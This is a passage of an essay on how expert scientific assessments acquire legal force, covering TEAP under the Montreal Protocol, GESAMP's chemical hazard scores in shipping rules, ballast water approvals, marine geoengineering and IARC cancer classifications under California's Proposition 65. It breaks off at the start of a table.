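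### Uses without a ready substitute

A phase-out needs exceptions for uses that still have no substitute. Under the Montreal Protocol, a government can nominate a use of a banned chemical as essential, and the parties can allow production for it. Any company that would rather not change has an interest in calling its use essential, so the parties need experts who can judge whether it really has no alternative or has not tried hard enough to find one.

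Aviation shows how hard that can be. Aircraft carry halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds, and airlines depend on existing stocks of the gas. TEAP's fire committee expects these to run out in about 2035, give or take four years. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, requires alternatives in cargo holds, but only in completely new aircraft designs submitted after 2024. The committee knew of no new design certified since then. Once certified, a fire-suppression system can stay in use for up to 50 years, because variants of the original aircraft come under the same certificate.

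The only serious alternative is a blend of carbon dioxide and a chemical called 2-BTP. Manufacturers are unwilling to pay for its full development without knowing whether future rules on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals, will ban it. A committee member told delegates in July that the industry was concentrating on aircraft emissions rather than replacing halon. This looks much like the situation in which Parson found industry participation weakest. Aircraft makers know how to solve the problem, but the rules don't yet give them an urgent reason to solve it.

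The fire committee depends on ICAO for figures on how much halon aircraft carry and how fast the fleet will grow. It has also started to use a source independent of the industry. It used University of Bristol measurements to map where halon is escaping in Europe, then compared those places with the locations of aircraft maintenance companies. It lacks similar data for most other regions.

If halon runs short, governments could permit new production as an essential use. But one delegate pointed out that a country can't know in advance how much halon the aircraft serviced on its territory will need each year, so the current procedure would probably not work. Other delegates saw no urgency because they didn't expect a shortage soon. One group of parties has banned new halon systems in cargo holds since the end of 2024 and will require operators to replace existing ones by the end of 2040, which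 should leave more halon for aircraft that can't do without it.

How experts define a use of the pesticide methyl bromide affects how much of it can be replaced. Exporters and importers still fumigate goods with it for two purposes that official figures often combine. Quarantine treatment has to kill almost every specimen of a foreign pest that could become established in a new country. Pre-shipment treatment controls common pests before goods leave and can be much less thorough, so more alternatives are good enough. The methyl bromide committee estimates that governments could cut use by about 3,000 tonnes a year by separating the two purposes and using those alternatives for pre-shipment treatment.

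The estimate does not oblige any government to act. New Zealand has sharply reduced its consumption under a national policy that tightens emission limits in steps until emissions are close to zero in 2032. Companies there responded by installing equipment to recapture the gas. As with CFCs, binding limits gave companies a reason to use technical options that the experts could only describe.

### The 2026 funding decision

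TEAP has less influence when its findings concern how much governments should pay. In 1990 governments set up the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of meeting the treaty's controls. Developed countries supply nearly all the money and replenish the fund every three years. The Meeting of the Parties decides the size of each replenishment after TEAP estimates how much money is needed.

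TEAP's latest estimate for 2027 to 2029 was between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that on 7 November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, which is 57% of TEAP's lower figure and 41% of its higher one. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier contributions.

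In the previous round, by contrast, TEAP estimated the need for 2024 to 2026 at about $1 billion, roughly double any earlier three-year budget, and the parties agreed on just under that amount, the largest replenishment ever. For 2021 to 2023 they had settled on $540 million, including $475 million in new contributions, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022). The 2026 total is higher than the one for 2021 to 2023, but the new contributions are about a quarter lower.

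Much of the dispute came from the question governments had set. They negotiated TEAP's instructions in November 2025 and asked for a method based on compliance with the treaty. TEAP took this to mean that it should calculate each country's cuts from its baseline, the reference amount in the treaty, rather than from what it actually consumes. A country that has a baseline of 100 tonnes, consumes 60 and must get down to 90 already complies, but the method still counts the cost of a 10-tonne cut.

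In Bangkok in July, Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States asked for estimates based on actual consumption. The American delegate complained of "scenarios that are maximalist", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The technology panel, TEAP, replied that it had followed its instructions. It also conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming that 19 developing countries would soon ratify the Kigali Amendment and become eligible for funding.

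China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the fund to match the needs TEAP had identified, and some developing countries thought TEAP's estimate was too low. The estimate left out digital tools for tracking refrigerants, the management of used refrigerants and the running costs of projects. Countries that use very little of these chemicals still have to train technicians and set up licensing systems, and TEAP acknowledged that its figures would leave them little money for anything else.

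The parties asked TEAP for further analysis, and its revised range was only about 4% lower than the one it had published in May. The method and the timing of payments made a bigger difference. In the May estimate, which the Ozone Secretariat summarises, the low figures assume cheaper conversions of factories and gradual funding, while the high figures assume costlier conversions and more money at the start:

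| Need for 2027–2029, US$ million | Low range | High range |
|---|---|---|
| HCFC phase-out | 451 | 573 |
| HFC reductions | 702–781 | 970–1,053 |
| Support for national offices and standard activities | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282–1,361 | 1,672–1,755 |

The difference between $695 million and TEAP's range shows that governments don't treat the panel's estimate as binding, even when they have set the method themselves. The two sides disagreed largely about what to count, so the difference doesn't show that TEAP miscalculated. It also doesn't prove that the donors simply refused to pay what was needed. According to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, American delegates had said repeatedly in 2025 that the last replenishment was too large and that the fund's Executive Committee would probably approve little more than half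 of it. The $335 million carried over equals about a third of that replenishment, which supports part of their complaint.

It is also too early to say that developing countries will miss their targets. Almost all parties have met their first HFC limits, and HFC use in developing countries began to fall in 2023. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the fund has approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million. That is much less than either figure in the dispute. But these were early steps, and by 1 January 2030 developing countries must also phase out HCFCs, apart from a small allowance for servicing existing equipment, while continuing to cut HFCs. TEAP expects them to need a further $1.1–1.3 billion between 2030 and 2032. If the parties have only postponed some of the cost, it will be added to that amount.

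Governments accepted TEAP's judgment of how quickly foam makers could stop using CFCs more readily than they accepted its estimate for the fund. Opposed interests may explain this difference too. In a technical group, a company with a different interest can show that a claim about a solvent is wrong. Donors and recipients also have opposed interests, but better expertise can't settle how much one group of countries should pay another.

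### Fewer reports and meetings

At the same November meeting, the parties cut the cost of TEAP's work. They restructured its Medical and Chemicals committee, reduced the number of in-person technical meetings and moved TEAP's annual presentation online. The methyl bromide and foams committees will now report every two years unless governments need something sooner.

One reason was money. According to the UNEP record of the July meeting, the treaty's executive secretary warned that cash could fall below the required reserve by 2031 and leave her office unable to operate. Some fields also had less to report, and a TEAP co-chair had said in July that the panel would consider less frequent meetings where technical progress was slow. For the Medical and Chemicals committee, which has about 40 members, the issue was whether to split it. Some governments thought that its work on inhalers and its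 work on industrial chemicals had little left in common. One of its co-chairs opposed a split because the two groups regularly worked on shared problems, and asked for four co-chairs instead.

Having the foams committee report every two years carries some risk. The committee is trying to explain why measurements of HCFC-141b, a chemical used to make insulating foam, don't match its models. The possible causes include new uses and higher production, and governments would want to know about either before the next scheduled report. TEAP can still alert them in its annual report, provided that the committee keeps investigating in the years when it doesn't have to publish.

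Fewer meetings could also make recruitment harder. One delegate said in July that online meetings save money but don't build the respect and trust that come from working together in person. Companies need TEAP's help with CFCs less than they did in 1989, so the experts TEAP hopes to attract may care more about the chance to work closely with the best people in the field.

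## Turning a hazard score into a legal requirement: GESAMP and shipping rules

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have to decide how to respond each time their panels report. For chemicals that tankers carry in bulk, governments decided most of this in advance by adopting a table that converts GESAMP's scores for a chemical into one of four pollution categories. Each category has fixed consequences for the ship.

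After a tanker unloads, some cargo stays in the tanks and pipes. The crew often has to wash it out before loading something else, and the cheapest way to get rid of the washings is to pump them into the sea. MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, restricts this, and its Annex II covers harmful liquids carried in bulk. The International Bulk Chemical Code (IBC Code), which is mandatory under Annex II, lists the type of ship and the equipment each chemical requires.

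### From test data to the chemical code

A new chemical goes through five steps, which IMO's *Assessment of Bulk Liquid Chemicals* describes:

1. The manufacturer sends its data to GESAMP's working group on hazardous substances and pays a fee of $6,500.
2. The group scores the chemical. The resulting hazard profile goes into a list that comes out once a year.
3. The manufacturer asks its national maritime administration to submit the chemical to IMO. Where possible, the company itself proposes the pollution category, the ship type and the other carriage requirements.
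4. A working group of IMO's pollution sub-committee evaluates the proposal and assigns the requirements. The chemical then enters an IMO circular, with an entry that covers all countries and has no expiry date.
5. Governments on IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee eventually add the entry to the IBC Code by amendment.

The fee applies to each substance or component, so a mixture of three components that GESAMP has never assessed costs $19,500. The company that wants to ship the chemical pays for the assessment, supplies the evidence and drafts the proposed outcome, but the division of work limits how far it can steer the result. GESAMP's experts assign the scores in the hazard profile, and a separate IMO working group uses that profile to assign the duties. Since the table is public, anyone with the profile can check whether the category is right.

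A ship can carry the chemical as soon as the circular lists it, so the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for the fifth step, which can be slow. In May 2019 the committee replaced the full text of the code's three chapters of chemical lists, and the new text took effect on 1 January 2021, according to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Seventy-Fourth Session* (2019).

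### The 13 rules

A hazard profile records how far a chemical builds up in living things, how easily it breaks down, how toxic it is to aquatic life and to mammals, how it affects human health over the long term, and how it interferes with other uses of the sea. Most of the scores are numbers. Experts score acute toxicity in water by the concentration that kills or harms half of the test organisms. A score of 1 means between 100 and 1,000 milligrams per litre, and each further point means the chemical is roughly ten times more toxic. A score of 4 covers 0.1 to 1 milligram per litre, and the top score, 6, covers anything at or below 0.01.

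The table that turns these scores into categories is in Appendix 1 of Annex II, which governments revised in IMO's *Resolution MEPC.118(52)* (2004). In plain words, its rules are:

| Rule | Profile | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acute toxicity 5 or 6 | X |
| 2 | Acute toxicity 4 and bioaccumulation 4 or more | X |
| 3 | Acute toxicity 4 and not readily biodegradable | X |
| 4 | Bioaccumulation 4 or more, not readily biodegradable, and long-term health effects | X |
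| 5, 6, 7 | Acute toxicity 4, 3 or 2 | Y |
| 8 | Bioaccumulation 4 or more, not readily biodegradable, and chronic toxicity "not 0" | Y |
| 9 | Chronic toxicity 1 or more | Y |
| 10 | An organic substance that floats or sinks | Y |
| 11 | Long-term health effects | Y |
| 12 | Anything that meets none of the other rules | Z |
| 13 | Low bioaccumulation, readily biodegradable, no long-term health effects, not an organic floater or sinker, and 0 in every other column | OS |

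OS stands for "other substances". The long-term effects that count are cancer, genetic mutations, reproductive harm and damage to organs, nerves or the immune system. When a chemical meets several rules, the strictest category applies.

Rule 8 probably adds to rule 9 by covering chemicals that nobody has tested for chronic toxicity. Rule 9 puts any chemical with a chronic toxicity score of 1 or more in category Y, but an untested chemical has no score, which is different from a score of 0. If so, rule 8 puts a persistent chemical that builds up in animals in category Y until someone shows that long exposure does no harm.

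Three chemicals from GESAMP's 2023 list show how the rules work:

- **Acetochlor**, a weedkiller, has an acute toxicity score of 4 and does not biodegrade readily. Rule 3 puts it in category X.
- **Acetone cyanohydrin**, a raw material for acrylic plastics, also scores 4 but biodegrades readily. Rule 3 therefore doesn't apply, and rule 5 puts it in category Y.
- **Acetic acid**, the acid in vinegar, scores 1. That is too low for rules 5 to 7, and none of the other rules for X or Y fits. It can't be an "other substance" either, since rule 13 would require a 0, so it falls into category Z under rule 12.

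The current version of the table gives the same results, and the IBC Code lists the three chemicals in these categories.

The first two chemicals have the same toxicity score and are in different categories only because they break down at different speeds. Acetone cyanohydrin is in category Y despite being extremely poisonous to people, because the pollution category measures danger to the sea and to those who use it, and rules 1 to 11 don't use the columns for acute toxicity to mammals. The IBC Code has separate safety criteria for hazards to the crew, and these can require a better-protected ship than the pollution category alone would.

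Any system of this kind can put chemicals with nearly identical test results in different categories. Suppose a chemical doesn't biodegrade readily and harms half of the test organisms at 0.9 milligrams per litre. It scores 4 and belongs in category X. At 1.1 milligrams it would score 3 and belong in category Y, although the two results are close enough that repeating the test might reverse them. A manufacturer whose chemical is near the threshold therefore has good reason to pay for another test, though other laboratories can check the measurement.

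The table also leaves out how much of a chemical ships carry, because it scores hazard rather than risk. But it is still based on a typical kind of exposure, since IMO defines every category by the harm a substance would do if a ship discharged it while cleaning tanks or emptying ballast. Separate rules on ship design address catastrophic spills after a collision.

### What each category requires

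Category X covers substances that present a "major hazard" to marine life or human health. Before the ship leaves the port where it unloaded, the crew must wash the tank and pump the washings ashore. A surveyor samples the washings, and the crew keeps washing until the chemical is no more than 0.1% of them by weight. The crew then pumps the rest of the tank's contents ashore. Any water that enters the tank afterwards may go into the sea only under the discharge standards.

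Those standards apply to X, Y and Z. A ship with its own engines must be moving at 7 knots or more during the discharge. Every ship must be at least 12 nautical miles from land, in water at least 25 metres deep, and must release the mixture below the waterline, where the ship's movement helps to dilute it. All such discharges are illegal south of latitude 60°S.

For most category Y cargoes, the crew can wash the tank at sea under these standards. They must wash it in port first if the cargo is thick or tends to solidify, or if it was not unloaded according to the ship's approved manual. The conditions for category Z are slightly looser. For example, ships built before 2007 do not have to release Z residues underwater, and a country can waive the 12-mile rule for ships that stay within its own waters. Cargoes classed as "other substances" are exempt from Annex II's discharge rules.

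The category also used to determine how good a ship's pumps had to be. Annex II limits how much cargo can remain in a tank and its pipes after unloading:

| Ship built | Category X or Y | Category Z |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 July 1986 | 300 litres | 900 litres |
| 1 July 1986 to 31 December 2006 | 100 litres | 300 litres |
| From 1 January 2007 | 75 litres | 75 litres |

The newest ships have the same limit for all three categories. Once better pumps became standard, governments no longer needed the score to decide who had to install them.

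Ships can pump washings ashore only if the port can receive them, so Annex II also obliges governments to ensure that ports have reception facilities. To help inspectors check compliance, the crew records each operation in a cargo record book, the surveyor endorses the entries for prewashes, and the ship keeps the book for three years after the last entry. Officials of any country that is party to the treaty can inspect the book while the ship is in one of its ports. This gives governments a record of what individual ships did, whereas most expert findings lead to no comparable record.

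A new hazard score doesn't automatically bind every ship, because it can make an existing ship unsuitable for its usual cargo. If moving a chemical to a stricter category would require changes to a ship's structure or equipment, the ship's flag state (the country where it is registered) can delay or modify the requirement for ships already built. The flag state must decide separately for each substance and report the ship, the cargoes and its reasons to IMO, which circulates them to the other parties. This means an owner doesn't have to scrap a tanker because of one laboratory result, but the government granting the relief may want to keep the ship on its register.

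Governments can also add duties without changing any score. In 2019 they tightened the rules for persistent floaters, which are oily or waxy substances that form slicks on the surface and neither evaporate nor dissolve much. Many of these were in category Y, so ships could wash their tanks at sea. The amendment requires a prewash in port for the thicker ones and those that melt at 0°C or above, but only in the waters of north-western and western Europe, the Baltic and the Norwegian Sea. The IBC Code marks the affected chemicals with a reference to the new rule. Categories apply worldwide, so moving all these substances to category X would have required ships everywhere to prewash, although the problem mattered most along particular coasts.

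### Carrying a chemical before its assessment

Under regulation 13 of Annex II, ships may not carry in bulk a substance that nobody has categorised or provisionally assessed, even if it is harmless.

Regulation 6.3 provides a temporary exception to the ban on carrying unassessed substances, so that new products don't have to stay in port until the experts finish. The governments involved in a shipment can agree on a provisional assessment, using the same 13 rules. The ship can't carry the substance until all of them agree. Once they do, the government of the country that produces or ships the substance must send IMO the details within 30 days.

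IMO calls the arrangement a tripartite agreement, typically between the exporting country, the importing country and the flag state. The agreement covers only the countries it names, and IMO limits it to three years, after which it "expires permanently". In that time the manufacturer is expected to get a GESAMP profile and a permanent entry in the circular. The permanent entry replaces the provisional one and allows the product to be shipped to every other market.

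These terms give the manufacturer a strong incentive to submit its data. It can start selling at once, but if it does nothing, it loses the right to ship the product after three years. If the agreement were renewable, the manufacturer could put off the assessment indefinitely. Once it was shipping to its main customers, it might see little point in paying $6,500 plus the cost of testing, particularly if it expected a stricter category than the provisional one.

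The provisional assessment is the weaker part of the arrangement. The exporting country wants the sale, the importing country wants the chemical and the flag state wants business for its ships. Their officials apply the rules before GESAMP has scored the substance, and all of them may prefer a mild result. Each country has a veto, which helps if one is more cautious than the others, but coastal states along the ship's route have no say. The three-year limit at least restricts how long a mistake can last. It also puts pressure on GESAMP and IMO to work quickly, because a company that submitted its data promptly would lose its market if the experts took too long.

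### How governments keep control of the rules

GESAMP's scores have legal consequences only because governments adopted the table, which they can amend by tacit acceptance. The Marine Environment Protection Committee adopts an amendment and sets a date on which the parties will count as having accepted it. The amendment fails only if at least a third of the parties, or parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage, object before that date. Otherwise it enters into force six months after that date.

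Under tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing is bound by an amendment, whereas a country that does not ratify a Montreal Protocol amendment stays outside it. Tacit acceptance also lets a party that objects in time stay out even when the amendment succeeds, while a government that loses a vote on a Montreal adjustment has to comply. The tonnage rule gives countries with large ship registries far more weight than others, so a fairly small group of them could block a change.

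Three changes to Annex II and its chemical code show how long the procedure takes. The dates for the third change come from IMO's *Resolution MEPC.344(78)* (2022).

| Change | Adopted | Accepted | In force | Months from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Annex II, including the 13 rules | 15 October 2004 | 1 July 2006 | 1 January 2007 | 26.5 |
| Prewash for persistent floaters; new chemical lists | 17 May 2019 | 1 July 2020 | 1 January 2021 | 19.5 |
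| New key to GESAMP's scores | 10 June 2022 | 1 May 2023 | 1 November 2023 | 16.7 |

Tacit acceptance is not especially fast. The ozone amendments took 19 to 27 months to go from adoption to entry into force, and the adjustments took 8 to 10. Under tacit acceptance, shipowners and ports benefit from knowing on the day of adoption when the rules will take effect, and from having them apply to nearly every ship from that date. Owners who order a tanker in the meantime can have it built to the new standard. The 2004 revision used the date this way, applying its strictest limit on residues to ships built from 1 January 2007.

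The slow procedure also does less harm here than it would in the ozone treaty, because governments need it only to change the general rules. A new chemical can be assigned a category based on its profile and added to the circular without changing the table.

Experts can still affect the table indirectly by changing how they score. The 2022 amendment replaced the key that explains the scores but did not change the 13 rules. In the original key, reproduced in *Guidelines for the Categorization of Noxious Liquid Substances*, one column recorded whether a chemical tainted seafood, but that column now records how easily the chemical catches fire. This had little effect on pollution categories because no rule for X or Y uses that column.

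The original key for the physical behaviour column had only three codes, for persistent floaters, other floaters and sinkers, and rule 10 puts organic substances with any of these codes in category Y. The new key adds gases, evaporators and dissolvers, and allows combinations such as SD, for a substance that sinks but also dissolves. If SD counted as a sinker code, a chemical could end up in category Y because the experts had described its behaviour in more detail, even though nobody had found it more harmful. Governments decided that an SD rating would not trigger category Y.

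That decision was reasonable, since a substance that dissolves is less likely to smother the seabed than one that stays there. It also left governments to decide whether the extra detail should matter in law, however precisely GESAMP described the chemical. A table for AI would need a similar procedure, because tests of AI models change far more often than tests of chemicals.

### Approving ballast water systems one at a time

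The 13 rules work because a laboratory can put any liquid chemical through much the same tests. Systems for treating ballast water are harder to compare. One system adds a disinfectant from a tank, another makes chlorine on board by passing a current through seawater, and a third uses ozone. The chemicals that reach the sea depend on the equipment, the dose, the water and how long the water stays in the ballast tank. Governments therefore separately review each system that uses active substances.

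IMO's *Methodology for information gathering and conduct of work of the GESAMP-BWWG* (2017) describes the two stages. The manufacturer tests its system and prepares an application, which a national administration checks for completeness and submits. GESAMP's ballast water group reviews the evidence and reports to the Marine Environment Protection Committee, which decides.

Basic Approval is a preliminary finding that the available information doesn't point to unacceptable harm to the environment, people or property. Final Approval comes after tests on land with working equipment, including tests of whether the treated water is still toxic when it leaves the system. The group checks that its earlier conclusions still hold and that the manufacturer has dealt with any concerns. A national administration can then issue a type approval certificate for the system.

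This review estimates exposure as well as hazard, unlike the chemical table. The group compares the concentration it expects in the surrounding water with the highest concentration it expects to be harmless, and considers the crew who handle the chemicals. This makes the assessment more realistic for a particular system, but takes more data and judgement than looking up a score.

Governments granted the first two Basic Approvals on 24 March 2006, eight months after they adopted the procedure. One went to a German system based on a disinfectant called Peraclean Ocean and the other to Electro-Clean, a South Korean system that disinfects water by electrolysis. Under both approvals, the flag state could authorise tests on board only after the concerns in GESAMP's report had been addressed to its "complete satisfaction". The German system received Final Approval two years later and the Korean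 one after about two and a half years.

By May 2026 governments had granted 65 Basic and 55 Final Approvals, according to IMO's *List of ballast water management systems that make use of Active Substances* (2026). They had granted 55 of the 65 Basic Approvals by May 2015. A system can now move from Basic to Final Approval in about a year. An electrolytic system from the Chinese shipbuilder COSCO received Basic Approval in April 2025 and Final Approval on 1 May 2026. Still, 120 decisions in 20 years is a modest number, and each one took up time at a committee meeting.

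IMO has a framework for deciding when a Basic Approval for one system can also cover another that uses the same active substance, so that experts don't have to assess the same chemical from the beginning each time. The second system still needs its own Final Approval.

The most important gap is that GESAMP's group checks whether treated water is safe to discharge but does not re-examine national tests of how well a system removes living organisms. IMO could therefore approve a system that passes the group's safety check but fails to stop invasive species. Only the national administration that supervised the tests could have noticed the failure.

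National administrations also decide whether systems that use ultraviolet light need IMO's approval. The rules cover only systems that use or produce active substances, and ultraviolet light may or may not produce them. Two countries could thus treat similar designs differently, and a manufacturer would prefer the country that required less paperwork. The default rule keeps unapproved systems off ships only if they are defined as needing approval.

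The conditions that come with an approval are weaker than they look. All but one of the 65 Basic Approvals include concerns, recommendations or limitations from GESAMP, but after the first two approvals the committee usually just "invited" the flag state to take them into account as the manufacturer developed the system. For Final Approvals, it normally invites the administration to verify that the manufacturer has followed GESAMP's recommendations before issuing a certificate. That administration is often the one that proposed the system. According to IMO's list, South Korea type-approved the GloEn-Patrol system on 4 December 2009, before IMO granted the Final Approval that should have come first, on 26 March 2010.

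An approval can also be narrower than a shipowner might assume. Seven systems later needed an extension before their Final Approval covered fresh water, where the chemistry is different. The Korean system, now called Electro-Cleen, received its extension in 2020, twelve years after its Final Approval. Improvements to the experts' methods also take time to become compulsory. Governments approved a revised methodology in July 2017, but required it only for new systems submitted for the committee's session in May 2019 or later. Manufacturers need some notice because they can't repeat years of testing every time the experts improve a method, but the group could still receive applications based on the older methodology for almost two years.

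Case-by-case approval is still a reasonable choice for ballast water, because a formula based on the disinfectant alone would miss the by-products that form in the tank. But reviewing products one by one takes up the experts' time, and the result depends heavily on what national officials do before and after the review.

### Marine geoengineering: advice without a rule in force

Marine geoengineering means deliberately intervening in the ocean, usually to slow climate change. The best-known technique is ocean fertilisation, in which ships add iron or other nutrients so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Fertilisation might store carbon, but it could also disrupt food webs or use up oxygen in deep water.

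In October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted amendments to control marine geoengineering. The amendments would require parties to prohibit any technique on a list unless the list allows permits for it. Ocean fertilisation is the only technique listed so far, and the list allows permits for it only for legitimate scientific research. Governments could add other techniques as evidence accumulated, and GESAMP was well placed to advise them. One of its working groups published a review of 27 proposed techniques in 2019.

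The list has no legal force, however, because two-thirds of the parties must ratify the amendments, and too few have done so. GESAMP can tell governments which techniques deserve attention, and governments can discuss the advice every year, but adding a technique to the list would not yet create any legal obligation.

GESAMP's chemical scores carry more legal weight partly because shipping companies were already moving chemicals in large volumes when governments wrote the rules, while marine geoengineering is still mostly limited to proposals and trials. The procedure also matters. Under tacit acceptance, governments opposed to the list would have had to object openly by a deadline, whereas under the ratification rule they can simply not ratify it.

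A chemical that nobody has assessed may not be shipped in bulk, so its manufacturer has to provide data. The 2013 amendments, by contrast, would restrict only the techniques on their list. Even after they enter into force, they won't cover a new technique until governments agree to add it.

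## Letting other laws act on a finding: IARC's cancer classifications

IMO's member governments wrote the table that gives GESAMP's scores legal effect. IARC's classifications gain legal effect when lawmakers elsewhere refer to them in their own laws, which doesn't require IARC's consent. For example, California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in November 1986, requires the state to publish a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer" and to include those that IARC identifies as carcinogens. Businesses in California may therefore have to warn customers about a chemical after an IARC working group in Lyon classifies it as a carcinogen.

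In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. Regulators in the United States, Europe and elsewhere disagreed. Monsanto and farm groups then challenged California's listing and the warning that came with it.

### From evidence to a group

A working group reviews evidence on cancer in people, cancer in laboratory animals, and how an agent acts in the body (mechanistic evidence). It grades each kind separately, then combines the grades.

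The experts rate the evidence from studies of people as "sufficient" when they are reasonably confident that chance, bias and confounding do not explain the link with cancer. Confounding means that something else the exposed people have in common caused the disease. They rate the evidence as "limited" when a causal link is credible but they can't rule out those explanations, and as "inadequate" when the studies are missing, weak or inconsistent.

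Evidence from animals normally counts as sufficient when studies find extra tumours in two species, or when two independent studies find them in one species. A single well-conducted study that finds them in both sexes can also be enough. Mechanistic evidence, such as evidence that an agent damages DNA, is strong when several kinds of experiment agree. It carries the most weight when it comes from people exposed to the agent, and less when it comes from human cells or other experiments.

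The combinations below come from IARC's Preamble, as amended in 2019. In the mechanistic column, "strong" means strong evidence that the agent has the key characteristics of a carcinogen, unless the row gives another meaning.

| People | Animals | Mechanistic evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not needed | Not needed | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | 1 |
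| Limited | Sufficient | Anything weaker than the row above | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Not needed | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with members in Group 1 or 2A | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in other experiments, limited or inadequate | 2B |
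| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in people | 2B |
| All other combinations | | | 3 |

The 17 experts who reviewed glyphosate found limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals. That combination leads to Group 2A.

The table leaves more room for judgement than GESAMP's 13 rules. Experts have to decide whether a set of studies provides sufficient or limited evidence, while a GESAMP toxicity score follows from a measured concentration. In exceptional cases, a working group may also choose a different category from the one the table gives, if it explains why. If members disagree substantially, the volume can set out the competing interpretations and how much support each had.

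The groups rank the strength of the evidence, and the words "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning. IARC does not estimate effects at doses below those in the available data, so a classification does not give the level of exposure at which the danger begins. Any threshold in a law has to come from another source. The title of IARC's series added to the confusion, because until 2019 it referred to the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks". IARC then changed this to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards".

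Agents are often placed in Group 3 because there is too little research to tell whether they cause cancer, and the classification doesn't mean that an agent is safe. Since 2019 a working group has been able to add a sentence describing a Group 3 agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity, but there is no separate group for such agents. A manufacturer can therefore hope for a lower classification, but not for one that means its product is harmless.

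### Choosing agents and experts

IARC considers an agent for review if people are exposed to it and there is some evidence or suspicion that it causes cancer. It normally chooses from its advisory group's recommendations, but it can add an agent if a new hazard emerges or an old classification urgently needs to be reviewed again. These choices affect the law because a chemical can't be added to California's list through IARC until IARC has reviewed it, however dangerous the chemical is.

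IARC keeps people with conflicts of interest out of the evaluation, whereas the Montreal Protocol's technology panel relied on its members' opposing interests. An expert who has essential knowledge and a conflict may join the discussion as an "Invited Specialist", but may not draft the text on cancer data or take part in the classification. Observers must agree not to influence the meeting. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and a summary of their interests so that outsiders can report anything undeclared. Working group members are expected to avoid paid work connected with the agents being evaluated until the full volume is published.

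IARC can exclude these people because it works mainly from published studies, which any qualified scientist can read. The technology panel, by contrast, needed know-how that existed only inside companies. But companies also hold unpublished safety studies, which regulators can demand and IARC cannot. This difference mattered in the glyphosate dispute.

### How a classification enters California law

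A chemical can be added to the Proposition 65 list in four ways. The state's experts can decide that tests clearly show it causes cancer, a body those experts consider authoritative can identify it as a carcinogen, or a state or federal agency can require a cancer label. The fourth way is through California's Labor Code, whose list of hazardous workplace substances includes those that IARC lists as human or animal carcinogens. The Proposition 65 list must include at least these substances.

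California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) publishes the list. For chemicals that arrive through the Labor Code, its role is "ministerial", meaning that it checks whether the condition is met and has no discretion over the result. When OEHHA announces that it intends to list a chemical, it invites comments only on whether IARC has identified the chemical as a carcinogen. In its notice on glyphosate, OEHHA explained that it could not consider arguments about "the weight or quality of the evidence" (quoted in *Monsanto Company v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment*, California Court of Appeal, 2018). It had to list glyphosate even though its own assessments in 1997 and 2007 had found no sign of a cancer hazard.

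Not every IARC classification has this effect. As the court describes the rule, a Group 2A chemical must join the list if IARC has also found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer. A Group 2B classification is not enough by itself, because IARC can assign it without sufficient evidence in either people or animals. Under the 2019 Preamble, strong mechanistic evidence can also place a chemical in Group 2A without sufficient evidence in either. By the court's description, such a chemical would not qualify automatically, even though IARC considers it a probable carcinogen. As with GESAMP's revised scores, when experts improve their method, lawyers may have to work out what the new results mean under an old rule.

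Starting 12 months after a chemical is listed, any business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before it knowingly exposes someone to the chemical. Listing also leads to a ban on discharging the chemical into sources of drinking water. Businesses that break either rule face penalties, which for a missing warning can reach $2,500 a day for each violation.

Once a hazard finding puts a chemical on the list, a business has to warn unless it can prove that its product poses "no significant risk", which means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed at that level throughout their lives. OEHHA can set a safe level for a chemical, or the business can hire experts to justify its own.

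Proving this is expensive because private citizens can sue to enforce the law. If the state's attorney general considers a private suit baseless, he must tell the person planning it, but his letter doesn't prevent the suit. Companies using glyphosate complained that they had to choose between printing a warning they believed to be false and paying to defend themselves in court. Even a company with a good defence might reasonably decide that printing the warning was cheaper.

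### Rules that leave more room to disagree

The US Hazard Communication Standard, a federal workplace rule, requires chemical manufacturers to label containers and supply safety data sheets for the people who handle them. Before 2012, manufacturers had to treat IARC's *Monographs* as establishing that a chemical was a carcinogen or potential carcinogen when they prepared these labels and sheets.

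In March 2012 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, replaced this with criteria based on an international system for classifying chemicals. Manufacturers now apply those criteria to the evidence themselves. They may adopt IARC's conclusion instead, but they don't have to. Even if they disagree with IARC, the safety data sheet must still state whether IARC has found the chemical to be a potential carcinogen, so that workers can see the finding.

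The European Union classifies chemicals through its own procedure. A member state usually submits a proposal, the Risk Assessment Committee of the European Chemicals Agency gives a scientific opinion, and the European Commission writes the classification into law. An IARC finding can prompt a proposal or serve as evidence, but has no automatic effect.

If the EU puts a pesticide's active ingredient in either of its two highest cancer categories, the law generally prohibits approval unless people's exposure is negligible. That can be much harsher than a warning, so the EU is not necessarily more lenient about hazards. It was apparently willing to attach serious legal consequences to a hazard classification, but it kept control of the classification.

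| Rule | Legal effect of an IARC finding | Who can reach another conclusion |
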